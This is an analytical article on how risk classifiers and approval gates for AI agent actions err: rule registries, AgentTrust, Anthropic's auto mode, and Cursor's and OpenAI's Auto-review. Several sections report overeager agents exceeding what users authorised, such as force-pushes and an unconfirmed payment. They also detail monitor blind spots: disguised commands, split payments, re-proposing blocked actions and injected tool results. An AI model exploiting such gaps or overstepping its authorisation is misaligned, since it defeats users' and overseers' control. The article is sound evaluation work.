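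A parser would handle these examples better. It breaks a command into the program, its options and its targets, so a classifier that also has a table of `rm`'s options could give the three deletions the same label and ignore the words in the commit message. That would establish the command's literal meaning, but often not its effect. The directory that `rm -r "$BUILD_DIR"` deletes depends on a value the shell fills in at run time. `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project's build file contains. Yang's example is an upload command that may be harmless or catastrophic, depending on the data another program feeds into it.

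AgentTrust has no shell parser. Yang explains that a full one would have many edge cases, and that developers would be tempted to make it run parts of a command to see what they produce, which a safety check must not do. A parser is on the project's roadmap, and Yang expects it to raise accuracy on disguised commands from about 93% to about 99%. The current design guarantees only that checking an additional rewritten version of a command never lowers its risk level, not that the level is high enough.

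SQL queries are more regular than shell commands, so parsing reveals more about them. A parser can distinguish a query that reads from one that deletes, and can detect a deletion with no condition limiting which rows it affects. It cannot detect from the query alone that a deletion will cause the database to remove related records elsewhere. Waghmare and Sufi therefore lower the risk label only for simple accepted forms. They ran three such queries on a test database, and the rows did not change. They treat this as a narrow check, not as evidence about arbitrary SQL.

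#### When no rule matches

A classifier also needs a label for calls that no rule recognises. Waghmare and Sufi use R4. AgentTrust allows these calls by default, so a dangerous command that no pattern covers will run unless an operator has changed the default to review. However, if the software crashes or cannot reach its language-model judge, AgentTrust sends the action to review.

When a proposal is unclear, Chen's system lists up to five valid actions that the agent may have meant and charges the highest price among them. This resembles the worst-case rule for missing information, but it guarantees a high enough price only if the list includes the intended action.

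These defaults determine what kind of error a new tool will cause. If a company connects its agents to a payroll service that no rule mentions, a default of R4 produces a false alarm on every harmless lookup, and someone will probably notice within a day. A default of allow produces misses, which people may not notice until a payment goes wrong.

A high default risk label protects only against calls the classifier does not recognise, but much of the under-classification in these systems comes from calls it recognises and labels too low.

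### Wrong entries in the table

Someone has to decide what each tool can do, and two careful people may disagree. MCP lets a tool's developer attach annotations, which are hints about whether the tool only reads, can destroy something, or interacts with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own levels. They rated read-only tools R0 and any other tool that reaches the outside world R4. They rated the remaining tools R3 if destructive and R1 if not. They could compare these levels with the registry's for 481 tools.

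The registry and the hints agreed on 363 tools and differed on 118. The hints gave a higher level for 85 of these and a lower one for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of hints produces R2. The default threshold requires approval for R2 and above. At that threshold, 20 tools that need approval under the registry's levels would run without it under the hints, and 41 would need approval only under the hints. Ten tools that the registry lists as R4 had a read-only hint.

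If the registry is right, a gate that relied on the hints would let those ten irreversible tools run unreviewed. But the registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI help, so the comparison cannot show whether the registry or the hints are wrong. The MCP specification warns against trusting a tool's hints unless the tool comes from a trustworthy source. The classifier passed 738 rule checks, but these cannot show that the registry is right, because their expected answers came from the registry's own rules.

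Sufi reviewed the risk labels of 150 tools in the registry, rating 148 and leaving two undecided. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for 6. If Sufi was right every time, the registry understated the risk of 45% of the tools in the sample.

The disagreement was greatest at R1, the highest level at which tools run without an approval request by default. The review included all 31 tools that the registry rates R1 (restorable), and Sufi rated 30 of them higher. Of the 34 R0 tools in the sample, Sufi rated 6 higher. R0 is far more common in the registry, so the overall rate of disagreement would probably be lower in a simple random sample.

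These figures are weak evidence of the registry's error rate. Sufi co-wrote the paper and, for 139 of the 148 ratings, approved AI-proposed levels in batches. At least one AI proposal was too low. It rated a browser search tool R0 and overlooked an option that writes the results to a file. Some differences also come from the scale. If a change also sends notifications, the registry labels it by whether someone can reverse the change, but a reviewer who counts the notifications as disclosures would choose a higher level. Waghmare and Sufi take the review as a sign that their definitions need work, which seems right. But the ratings were higher than the registry's labels eleven times as often as they were lower, which gives little reason to assume that the registry's errors are mostly false alarms.

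### Effects that the label leaves out

A label that is right in ordinary circumstances can be too low in unusual ones. The registry puts git's commit tool at R1 because git has a documented way to undo a commit, the soft reset, which moves the branch back without changing the files. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small repositories and found that after an ordinary commit, the soft reset restored the branch, the staging area and the files.

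They then tried the soft reset on a commit that completed a merge, which combines two lines of work. Before such a commit, git keeps markers recording that a merge is in progress. In both test cases, the soft reset restored the branch, staging area and files but not the markers. R1 requires the documented undo to restore the earlier state, and here it did not. This shows that the registry's stated reason for R1 fails when a merge is pending. It does not prove that the commit was irreversible, because some other recovery method might restore the earlier state.

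The same undo can damage someone else's work. If a colleague commits after the agent, moving the branch back by one commit removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. In a database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table erased the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check for restoration alone would have passed.

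Saved copies have a similar problem. When someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the later edit in all eight test cases. Merging the two sets of changes kept the later edit when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Waghmare and Sufi ran these recovery procedures in their test setup, but the classifier does not run them, so an R1 label based on a saved copy is only as reliable as the recovery procedure the operator has installed.

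A git-specific rule could check whether a merge is pending before it assigns R1. A rule that receives only the tool's name and arguments cannot distinguish the two kinds of commit, so to be sound it would have to assign the higher level to both. No check made when the agent proposes the action can determine whether someone will commit later. A safer undo procedure can help in that case. In the tests, a guard that first checked whether the branch had moved did not undo the commit, which preserved the colleague's work.

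### Equivalent commands and AgentTrust's errors

Text patterns are especially likely to miss an action in an unfamiliar form. Yang tested AgentTrust on 300 scenarios written during its development and on 630 more that cover a wider range of software and include about 95 disguised commands. In the results below, the miss rate is the share of actions labelled "block" that AgentTrust would have let run, with or without a warning.

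| | 300 scenarios | 630 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Miss rate | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Miss rate without the rewriting step | 5.4% | 15.7% |
| Miss rate with a language model as second opinion | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| False-alarm rate with the second opinion | 9.0% | 4.8% |

Removing the rewriting step made no difference on the 300 scenarios, which contain few disguised commands, but it more than doubled the miss rate on the set of 630. Someone who had tested only on the first set could reasonably have dropped the step as useless.

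Yang reports a headline accuracy of 96.7% on the 630 scenarios, not 95.4%. That means 21 errors in total, but a miss rate of 6.4% on the 344 actions that AgentTrust should have blocked means 22 misses, so the accuracy and the miss rate cannot describe the same run.

Neither figure cleanly measures performance on new commands, because when one of the 630 scenarios exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. Some of the correct answers therefore come from rules written for those scenarios. Yang discloses this practice, which is a sensible way to improve a product, but the miss rate on commands not used to patch the rules could be considerably higher.

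#### Whether the errors run upward or downward

AgentTrust assigned the expected risk level in 73.7% of the 300 scenarios and the wrong level in the other 79. Yang does not report how many of these were too high or too low. In a slightly different configuration, about 35 of the 73 errors were between high and critical, which usually lead to the same verdict. In all four of the paper's examples of errors, AgentTrust rated the risk too low. In one, it assigned no risk to installing a package with a misspelled name, which the benchmark rates as high risk. The examples illustrate types of failure, so we cannot infer from them what share of all the errors were too low.

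The verdict errors lean more clearly toward understating risk. The reported rates correspond to 7 misses among the 129 actions that AgentTrust should have blocked and 3 false alarms among the 133 that it should have allowed. The seven misses make the rules unsound by the benchmark's own labels. Yang assigned those labels alone, following a written rubric, so other people might dispute some of them.

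Accurate verdicts can conceal risk labels that are far too low. An older version, 0.3.0, gave the right verdict in 94.0% of the 300 scenarios but the right risk level in only 31.3%. A software fault capped risk levels at medium, even when a high or critical rule matched. The next version removed the cap and added 18 rules, and risk-level accuracy rose to 76.7%. The fault would have had little effect on a gate that used the verdicts, but a gate that required approval at "high" would have missed nearly everything it was meant to catch.

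Adding patterns helps only if they cover the right commands. Yang wrote a simple list of 50 patterns for comparison, and it missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions in the 300 scenarios. When AgentTrust grew from 86 rules to 170, its verdict accuracy on those scenarios fell from 97.7% to 97.0%, or to 95.0% without four rules written for the benchmark's made-up web addresses. The scenarios left little room for improvement, so the added rules may well have helped on other commands.

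The second opinion in the table came from DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, which judged every action the rules had not blocked. The system then used the more severe verdict. On the 300 scenarios, the rules alone missed 7 dangerous actions, the model alone missed 3, and together they missed 1. Combining classifiers this way works well when they make different mistakes, but here it also made the false-alarm rate about four times as high.

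#### Tests that leave out unrecognised forms

The way a test counts missed variants can also hide them. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) tests a gate in Metere's own agent software. The gate checks chat messages for attacks and leaked secrets, and compares the agent's audit log with the changes the agent made. It does not label shell commands, but it relies on text patterns in much the same way.

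Metere reports that the gate achieved 100% recall on both messages built from templates and messages written by language models. The templates reproduce patterns that the gate already detects, so a perfect score on them was almost inevitable. The model-written messages could have been a harder test, but Metere counted one as risky only if the gate blocked it or it matched a separate, broader set of patterns. Risky messages that neither check caught were left out of the calculation, so they could not count as misses.

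Metere later added five patterns for secrets in unusual formats and improved an existing one. Across 400 messages from four language models, the gate then blocked 295, up from about 258. Recall was 100% both before and after the change. If the 295 blocked messages are a fair count of the risky ones, the original patterns would have caught only about 87% of them. This estimate is rough because the two counts come from separate runs, but it is more informative than the recall figures.

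An agent can also take the same action through a different tool. An early version of Chen's system assigned 1,000 units to a command to delete a database table when it came through the database tool. The system classified a general-purpose tool that passes on raw database commands as an external commitment, so it assigned the same deletion only 230 units. With a budget of 500, it would have refused the first and run the second. The revised version parses the command inside the general-purpose tool before assigning units, so the deletion gets 1,000 either way.

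### Tools and environments that change

A table records what its tools did when someone last checked them. Waghmare and Sufi tie their results to one fixed version of the registry and warn that entries can become outdated as tools or deployments change. If a vendor updates a "save note" tool so that it also shares each note with the whole company, the classifier keeps assigning the old label because the tool's name and arguments are the same. The R4 default does not apply, because the tool is still in the table.

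A registry could protect against this by storing the version of the tool that someone reviewed and treating any other version as unrecognised. Every update would then cause false alarms until a person checked it. This protection may not be possible for a service that runs on the vendor's own computers, since the vendor can change what the service does without publishing a new version number.

The tool's surroundings can change as well. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a web form, closed the browser tab and tried to recover the text by reopening the tab. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. Test conditions differed between the browsers, so the browser may not explain the whole difference. Even so, if an operator had tested only the plain text box in Firefox and declared closing a tab "restorable",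 the label would be too low in Safari, and also in Firefox on any site with a rich-text editor. The registry's general label for closing a tab is R3, and Sufi rated closing the browser R4.

Chen's system deals with changes over a shorter period. After it prices an action, it issues a permission that is valid only while the relevant data and pricing rules stay the same. If either changes before the action runs, the system must reprice the action or use the safer substitute. This prevents an agent from reusing a price set for a different situation, but the price would still be wrong if a tool behaved differently from its specification.

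### Harmful sequences

The session guard described earlier raises the label of calls that could send data out once the agent has read any data. Waghmare and Sufi tested it by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on two public benchmarks. Of these runs, 949 included an attacker's planted instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of those, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

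The guard caught all 29, while a simpler rule based on reads and writes caught 18. On the harmless runs, the guard made 1,904 approval requests and the simpler rule made 1,895. The guard therefore caught 11 more with only nine extra requests, which looks like an excellent trade.

All eleven came from simulated workplace chat tasks and depended on treating web fetches as a possible leak. The registry labels a fetch R0, although fetching also sends data to another computer. When Waghmare and Sufi modelled web fetches as ordinary reads, the guard caught 18 of the 29, the same number as the simpler rule, and made 1,891 requests. The benefit in this test therefore came from one judgment about one kind of tool. That judgment was probably correct, but the guard would also miss leaks through a tool whose outgoing channel nobody had thought of.

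Twenty-nine catches out of 29 is a small sample. If the cases were independent, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be about 9.8%, but they involve one model and related tasks, so they provide less information than independent cases would. The count also omits the 18 successful attacks that the researchers could not trace to an action. The nine extra requests add to the many that both rules make. Under the guard, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without any request.

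Waghmare and Sufi also tried lowering the label for additions to private files when the system had saved a copy first. This removed 15 approval requests, 14 in runs with planted instructions and one in a harmless run. It therefore saved users almost no effort in ordinary runs and mainly reduced scrutiny of runs under attack, although the guard still caught all 29 identified actions.

Small payments can add up in the same way as small disclosures. In the early version of Chen's system, a $500 refund cost 675 units, which was more than the budget of 500, so the system refused it. Ten $50 coupons were each within the cap for small payments and cost nothing, so the system issued all ten. Each label followed the rules, and the customer still received $500. The revised version prices the running total $E$ for each customer over a period of time:

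$$\text{price} = 1.5 \times \max(E - 50,\ 0)$$

At $E = 500$ this gives 675, the same as for the single refund. Charging for each coupon as it came would still have let the first few through before the budget ran out, so the revised system calculates one charge for a known group of payments. In this test, it refused all ten. This works only when the system detects that the payments belong together.

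AgentTrust looks for seven kinds of harmful sequence, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and then sending it out. Switching this feature off did not change AgentTrust's accuracy or miss rate on either set of scenarios. Yang points out that this is little evidence of whether the feature works, because every scenario is a single action and the test clears the session's history between scenarios. A benchmark of single actions cannot measure how often a classifier misses harmful sequences.

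## Learned classifiers and their published error rates

Written rules can detect a deletion, but they cannot determine from a request in ordinary language whether the user wanted it, so developers use learned classifiers for that judgment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, all run such classifiers on some of their agents' actions, but they differ widely in how much they have published about the error rates.

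### Three designs

Learned classifiers for agents come in three main designs, which differ mostly in how much of the agent's work they receive.

| Design | Input | Output | Where the threshold lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard model | A conversation, usually judged by its last message | "Safe" or "unsafe" | The probability at which the answer becomes "unsafe" |
| Prompted language model | A written policy, one proposed action and part of the history | Allow or block, often with a reason | The wording of the prompt |
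| Trajectory model | The full record of messages, actions and results | One label for the whole run | One unsafe step makes the run unsafe |

Developers make a small guard model by taking a general language model with a few billion parameters and training it further on labelled examples. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses the standard method, which adjusts the model to minimise

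$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gives that label. The sum penalises a risky example labelled safe no more than a safe example labelled risky. A developer who would rather have false alarms than misses has to change the mix of training examples or move the threshold. Software that simply takes the likelier of the two answers is using a threshold of 50%, whether or not anyone chose it.

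A prompted language model needs a written policy but no further training. An instruction such as "when in doubt, block" shifts the threshold, but nobody can tell by how much without testing the new prompt.

Guard models such as LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard judge whether the last message in a chat is safe, which can miss harm done earlier in an agent's run. The *AgentDoG* models judge the whole run instead. They are also small and fine-tuned, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so a model's size does not settle how much it reads. Each step $t_i$ in their input consists of an action and its result, and the correct label is

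$$y = \text{unsafe} \iff \text{at least one step } t_i \text{ is unsafe}.$$

One of the paper's cases shows why a classifier's input matters. A user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent searches the user's contacts and finds three people with that name: a coworker, a classmate and a gym trainer. It assumes the user means the coworker, sends the money and reports success in a message that looks harmless. A classifier that receives only the user's request and the agent's calls can compare the name with the contact number in the payment, but it would need the full record to detect that there were two other candidates.

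The full record is also available only after the action has run, because it includes the result of each step. To stop the payment, a gate would have to give the trajectory model an unfinished record that ends with the proposed action. The model was trained only on complete runs, so it may do worse on unfinished records.

Error rates per action can't be compared directly with error rates per run. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, about 33% of harmless runs with 100 reviewed actions will contain at least one false alarm.

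### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Anthropic described the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026. The classifier doesn't review read-only tools, file edits inside the project, or actions covered by the user's own permissions. Anthropic warns in its configuration reference that even a narrow permission, such as one to run a project's tests, can let a destructive argument through unreviewed. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which improves coverage but makes each of those commands wait for a verdict.

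The classifier is a prompted language model. A fixed part of the prompt explains how to work out what an action really does and what the user has authorised. Customers can edit the other parts, which list trusted systems, actions to block and exceptions. Anthropic's defaults for the March classifier listed only the repository the user was working in as trusted. They also included more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as leaking data, disabling logs, running code from untrusted sources and changing other people's jobs. One exception allowed the agent to install packages that the project already listed as requirements.

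Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the classifier's input because the agent might argue for a bad action, for example by claiming to own the files it is trying to delete. It also removes tool results because an attacker's instructions usually enter through them. If a file contains instructions to send the user's passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to do so, the classifier never receives the file but can still block the transfer because the user did not ask for it.

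This protection hides some facts from the classifier. The classifier can check a script that the agent has just written, because the text is part of the agent's own call. But the contents of a script that was already in the project would appear only in a tool result, which the classifier does not see, so it would apparently have to judge the command by the script's name and the calls around it. Anthropic also acknowledges that the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or made it up.

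Anthropic tested other inputs before choosing this one. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on a set of real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. With the user's messages removed too, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

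Each action goes through up to two stages. In the first, the model is told to "err on the side of blocking" and answers yes or no in a single token, without reasoning. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, the same model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

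### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions: real calls, overeager actions, and data leaks. The first two sets came from its own employees' sessions. The data leaks were synthetic, and many were disguised.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
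| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, and all it can do is clear them or leave them blocked. It can never catch a risky action that the first stage let through, so it cannot lower the miss rate, and it raises the rate as soon as it clears one risky action. If $m_1$ is the miss rate of the first stage and $q$ is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage clears, the miss rate of the whole system is

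$$m = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,q.$$

The published rates imply that, among the actions the first stage flagged, the second stage cleared about 11% of the overeager actions, about 4% of the data leaks and about 95% of the false alarms. The system uses the lower of the two stages' labels, so it would be sound only if both stages were.

Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how much harm a missed action would do. If 20 out of 10,000 actions are risky, adding the second stage avoids about 800 false alarms and causes about 2 more misses, or nearly 400 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to one retry, since the agent tends to find another way to continue. Avoiding 400 retries is worth the loss of a scratch file but not of a production database.

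But using only the first stage would interrupt users too often. Auto mode stops the agent after 20 refusals in a session. With the first stage's false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 reviewed actions on average, compared with 5,000 at the 0.4% rate of both stages together. Many users would probably turn the classifier off, and it would then catch nothing. The second stage therefore seems reasonable for ordinary coding, though this argument is much weaker for an agent with access to production systems.

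#### How far to trust the 17%

The interval given earlier for 9 misses in 52, 9.4% to 29.7%, comes from the Wilson method. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ examples, the 95% limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The classifier missed 9 of 52 actions, or about 17%, but with a sample this small, the true miss rate on similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

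Even this is only illustrative, because the first-stage rate of 6.6% that Anthropic reports doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses. Three misses in 52 would be 5.8%, and four would be 7.7%. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the rates may be averages over several runs. Repeating the test on the same 52 actions would show how consistent the classifier is, but would reveal little about its accuracy on other actions. The rise from 6.6% to 17% amounts to only five or six actions. The second stage could not have reduced the misses, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

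The way Anthropic chose and used the 52 actions could also make the miss rate look too low. An employee refused each action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and compare possible inputs, and a classifier usually does somewhat better on examples that influenced its design than on new ones.

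The synthetic leaks give a more precise figure. Fifty-seven misses in 1,000 would have an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%, which does not overlap with the interval for overeager actions. Overeager actions are therefore likely harder for the classifier to catch, although generated examples tend to resemble each other, so the interval is probably too narrow. The difference makes sense because sending credentials to an unknown server is nearly always wrong, while a force-push can be what the user wanted.

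Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 calls behind its 0.4% false-alarm rate included any that would normally skip the classifier. If they did, and Anthropic counted them as allowed, the rate among calls that the classifier reviews would be higher. Anthropic also doesn't say how it established that the blocked calls were harmless. If some were harmful, the true false-alarm rate would be lower.

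All these rates are for the March version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's current documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer results from different tests.

### Misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said as permission. In one example, the user said "clean up the PR" and the agent proposed a force-push. A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes that a developer submits for review. A force-push replaces a branch on the server with the agent's version and can erase commits that other people have added.

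The classifier's instructions are enough to reach the right answer in this case:

1. The action matches a block rule, because it overwrites history on a shared server.
2. Auto mode allows ordinary pushes to the branch the agent is working on, but this exception does not cover replacing the branch's history.
3. The user asked for a cleanup and did not mention a force-push. Under Anthropic's rules, whatever the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.
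4. The classifier should therefore block the action.

The error occurs at step 3 and is easy to make. Developers often tidy a pull request by merging its many small commits into one, and updating the branch afterwards normally takes a force-push. A user who meant that would have wanted the force-push. But "clean up" could also mean removing leftover debugging code or rewriting the description, and neither requires replacing any history. The request therefore makes the force-push plausible but does not authorise it.

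An earlier approval can mislead the classifier in the same way. If the user approved one force-push an hour ago, the record appears to show consent for another, even though the user approved only the first. The same problem arises when an agent delegates work to a second agent. The first agent's instructions replace the user's messages, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the record still shows that the idea came from an agent.

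This pattern may explain why the version without user messages had the fewest misses, since it had no user statements to mistake for permission. It also could not recognise real permission, which would account for its false alarms.

Anthropic tried to correct the error by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its current configuration reference gives a more precise rule, under which a user's message overrides a block only if it directly and specifically describes the exact action. For example, asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. People can use this rule to determine the correct label, but the model still has to apply it, so the added precision is not evidence of a lower miss rate.

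The current version also has rules that no permission can override. By default, these block sending data outside the user's environment. Consent is irrelevant under these rules, so the classifier cannot misjudge it, although it can still fail to recognise a leak. Users who want to send the data have to run the command themselves or leave auto mode. A user's request can still authorise a force-push, so the classifier can still misjudge consent in that case.

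### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor released its own system, Auto-review, in May 2026. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the order of checks. Calls on the user's approved list run immediately. Other shell commands run in a sandbox if they can work within its limits. The classifier reviews all other calls, including commands that failed in the sandbox and that the agent asks to rerun outside it.

Auto-review's classifier is a small model, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. Before deciding, it can open the file behind a command such as `python script.py`, search the project and list its folders, but it cannot change anything (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). It can therefore check a file's contents, which auto mode's classifier may lack, but it also reads text that an attacker could have written, which Anthropic tries to avoid. A model with very little reasoning sometimes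 took longer to reach a worse answer.

Gomes and McPeak built their tests from about 12 hours of Cursor employees' sessions, reduced to 6,122 labelled cases, and added synthetic cases such as reading secrets or changing production data. They removed duplicates of common actions, which gives unusual actions more weight than they have in practice, so an error rate on those cases would not be the rate users experience. They also ran the same case several times to find inconsistent verdicts, such as six approvals and four blocks. They treated these as a sign of unclear instructions and rewrote the instructions. If a classifier that gates actions is inconsistent, an agent may get a blocked borderline action approved by proposing it again.

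Gomes and McPeak had to update the labels in their tests whenever they changed the policy. Auto mode's policy has changed too. In March, one of its rules blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, but the current default allows them. Allowing such a push would have been a miss in March but would be correct now.

According to Gomes and McPeak, the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode have at least one interruption. Neither figure is an error rate. If a share $\pi$ of the reviewed actions is risky, $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of actions blocked is

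$$b = \pi(1 - m) + (1 - \pi)f.$$

Knowing $b$ leaves three unknowns. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 reviewed actions are risky and the classifier blocks 40. It might have caught all 10 and wrongly blocked 30 harmless actions, or caught none and wrongly blocked 40. The miss rate would be 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, while the false-alarm rate would barely change, from 3.0% to 4.0%.

Gomes and McPeak compare their 7% with the figure for some business customers, who previously had about 40% of actions blocked. The comparison suggests fewer interruptions, but it cannot show how large the improvement is, because the 7% is a share of chats and the 40% is a share of actions.

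Cursor's documentation and launch announcement give no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the classifier. The documentation says the classifier can make both kinds of error, and the announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, tells users not to treat the feature as a security boundary.

### OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex

OpenAI's system has the same name as Cursor's but a different design. Its reviewer is a separate Codex agent that decides whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the original agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the proposed action, but not the original agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can make read-only checks of its own but rarely does.

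In the Zhang Wei example, this reviewer's input could show that the search had found three people. But the input also includes the agent's account of what it is doing and the output of tools, both of which Anthropic removes. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving an action that the user had not approved. The shorter record did better in Anthropic's comparison of inputs, but that comparison used one model and a small test set, so the better choice could differ for another system.

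Codex also lets users give explicit consent. After a refusal, the user can select the blocked action and approve one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of block. Because the approval is for a specific action, it leaves much less to infer than a request to clean something up.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on real requests from March 2026 that OpenAI's staff had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. If every request was harmless, the false-alarm rate was 0.9%. But staff may have approved some dangerous requests, for example when they were tired, and the test would count the reviewer's correct refusals of those as errors.

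Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on constructed cases, where it missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. On prompt injections, in which text from a third party tries to redirect the agent, it missed 0.7% of attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering raised the miss rate to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the extra cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, part of the 9.8% reflects disputed labels rather than errors by the reviewer.

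The reviewer also caught 96.1% of runs on the hard part of the MonitoringBench benchmark. A run counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse at least one action in it. A run with several suspicious actions gives the reviewer several chances, so the 3.9% miss rate is not comparable with a miss rate for single actions.

| | Claude Code auto mode, March 2026 | Cursor Auto-review | Codex Auto-review, April 2026 |
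|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewed actions blocked | Not given | About 4% | About 1% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.4% | Not given | About 0.9%, if all user-approved requests were harmless |
| Miss rate on real risky actions | 17% | Not given | Not given |
| Miss rate on constructed cases | 5.7% (data leaks) | Not given | 9.7% (overeager actions); 0.7% or 9.8% (prompt injections) |
| Number of risky test cases | 52 real, 1,000 synthetic | Not given | Not given |

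The miss rates of 9.7% for OpenAI's reviewer and 17% for Anthropic's classifier don't establish that OpenAI's reviewer misses fewer overeager actions. OpenAI generated its cases, while Anthropic collected its own from real sessions, and each company decided for itself what the user had authorised. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases it used, so nobody can calculate an interval for its rate. Also, 9.7% lies inside the interval for Anthropic's 17%, so the two systems could have the same miss rate.

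## How distribution shift changes an error rate

A miss rate is an average over the risky actions in a test. If a company's agents start proposing different actions, that average can change even if the classifier stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift, also called distribution shift, as any difference between two settings in the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels. For agents, it helps to separate five kinds.

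| What changes | Example | Effect on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| How common risky actions are | A more careful version of the agent proposes half as many risky actions of every kind | None, but precision changes |
| The mix of risky actions | Data leaks become rarer and force-pushes more common | Rises or falls, within a limit that depends on the size of the change |
| What a command does | A script that resets a test database runs at a company where it resets the production database | Can rise sharply while the commands stay the same |
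| Which actions exist | The company connects its agents to a payroll service | Unknown until someone tests the new actions |
| How the agent responds to the gate | The agent proposes a refused action again in another form | May stay the same per attempt while more harmful actions get through |

These shifts often occur together. A team that moves its agents from web development to database work will probably change the number of risky actions, the mix of types, and the tools involved.

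### When risky actions become more or less common

The miss rate is the share of risky actions that the classifier fails to flag. If an agent proposes half as many risky actions of every kind, the mix of risky actions stays the same, and so does the miss rate. The false-alarm rate also stays the same, as long as the mix of harmless actions does not change. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove this for any fixed classifier. They call this kind of change label shift, and other researchers call it prior probability shift.

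Precision does change, because it depends on how common risky actions are. In the earlier example, it rose from 29% to 81% when risky actions became ten times as common.

Under label shift, it is also possible to estimate the new share of risky actions without labelling any of them. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of actions blocked, $b$, gives the share that are risky, $\pi$, in terms of the miss rate $m$ and the false-alarm rate $f$:

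$$\pi = \frac{b - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

With the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode, blocking 0.57% of actions implies that about 0.2% are risky. If the share blocked rose to 2%, the estimate would rise to 1.9%. But the extra blocks could also come from a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 1.8%, with no more risky actions than before. The block rate is the same in both cases, and Lipton and colleagues' method assumes that the error rates have not changed.

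*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) similarly argues that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior probability shift from covariate shift, in which inputs change in frequency but each input keeps the same chance of being risky. In the auto mode example, reviewing some of the blocked actions would show whether risky actions or false alarms had become more common. About 80% of the blocked actions would be risky in the first case, and about 8% in the second.

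### When the mix of risky actions changes

Suppose a classifier misses 1% of data leaks and 11% of force-pushes, and its test set contains nine leaks for every force-push. Its miss rate on the test set is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. If leaks and force-pushes become equally common, the miss rate rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 11% = 6%, even though the classifier is just as good at catching each of them.

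There is a limit to how far a change like this can raise the miss rate. Let $p_k$ be the share of risky actions of kind $k$ in the test, $q_k$ their share in use, and $m_k$ the miss rate for that kind. Suppose no kind becomes more than $\rho$ times as common, so $q_k \le \rho\, p_k$ for every $k$. Then

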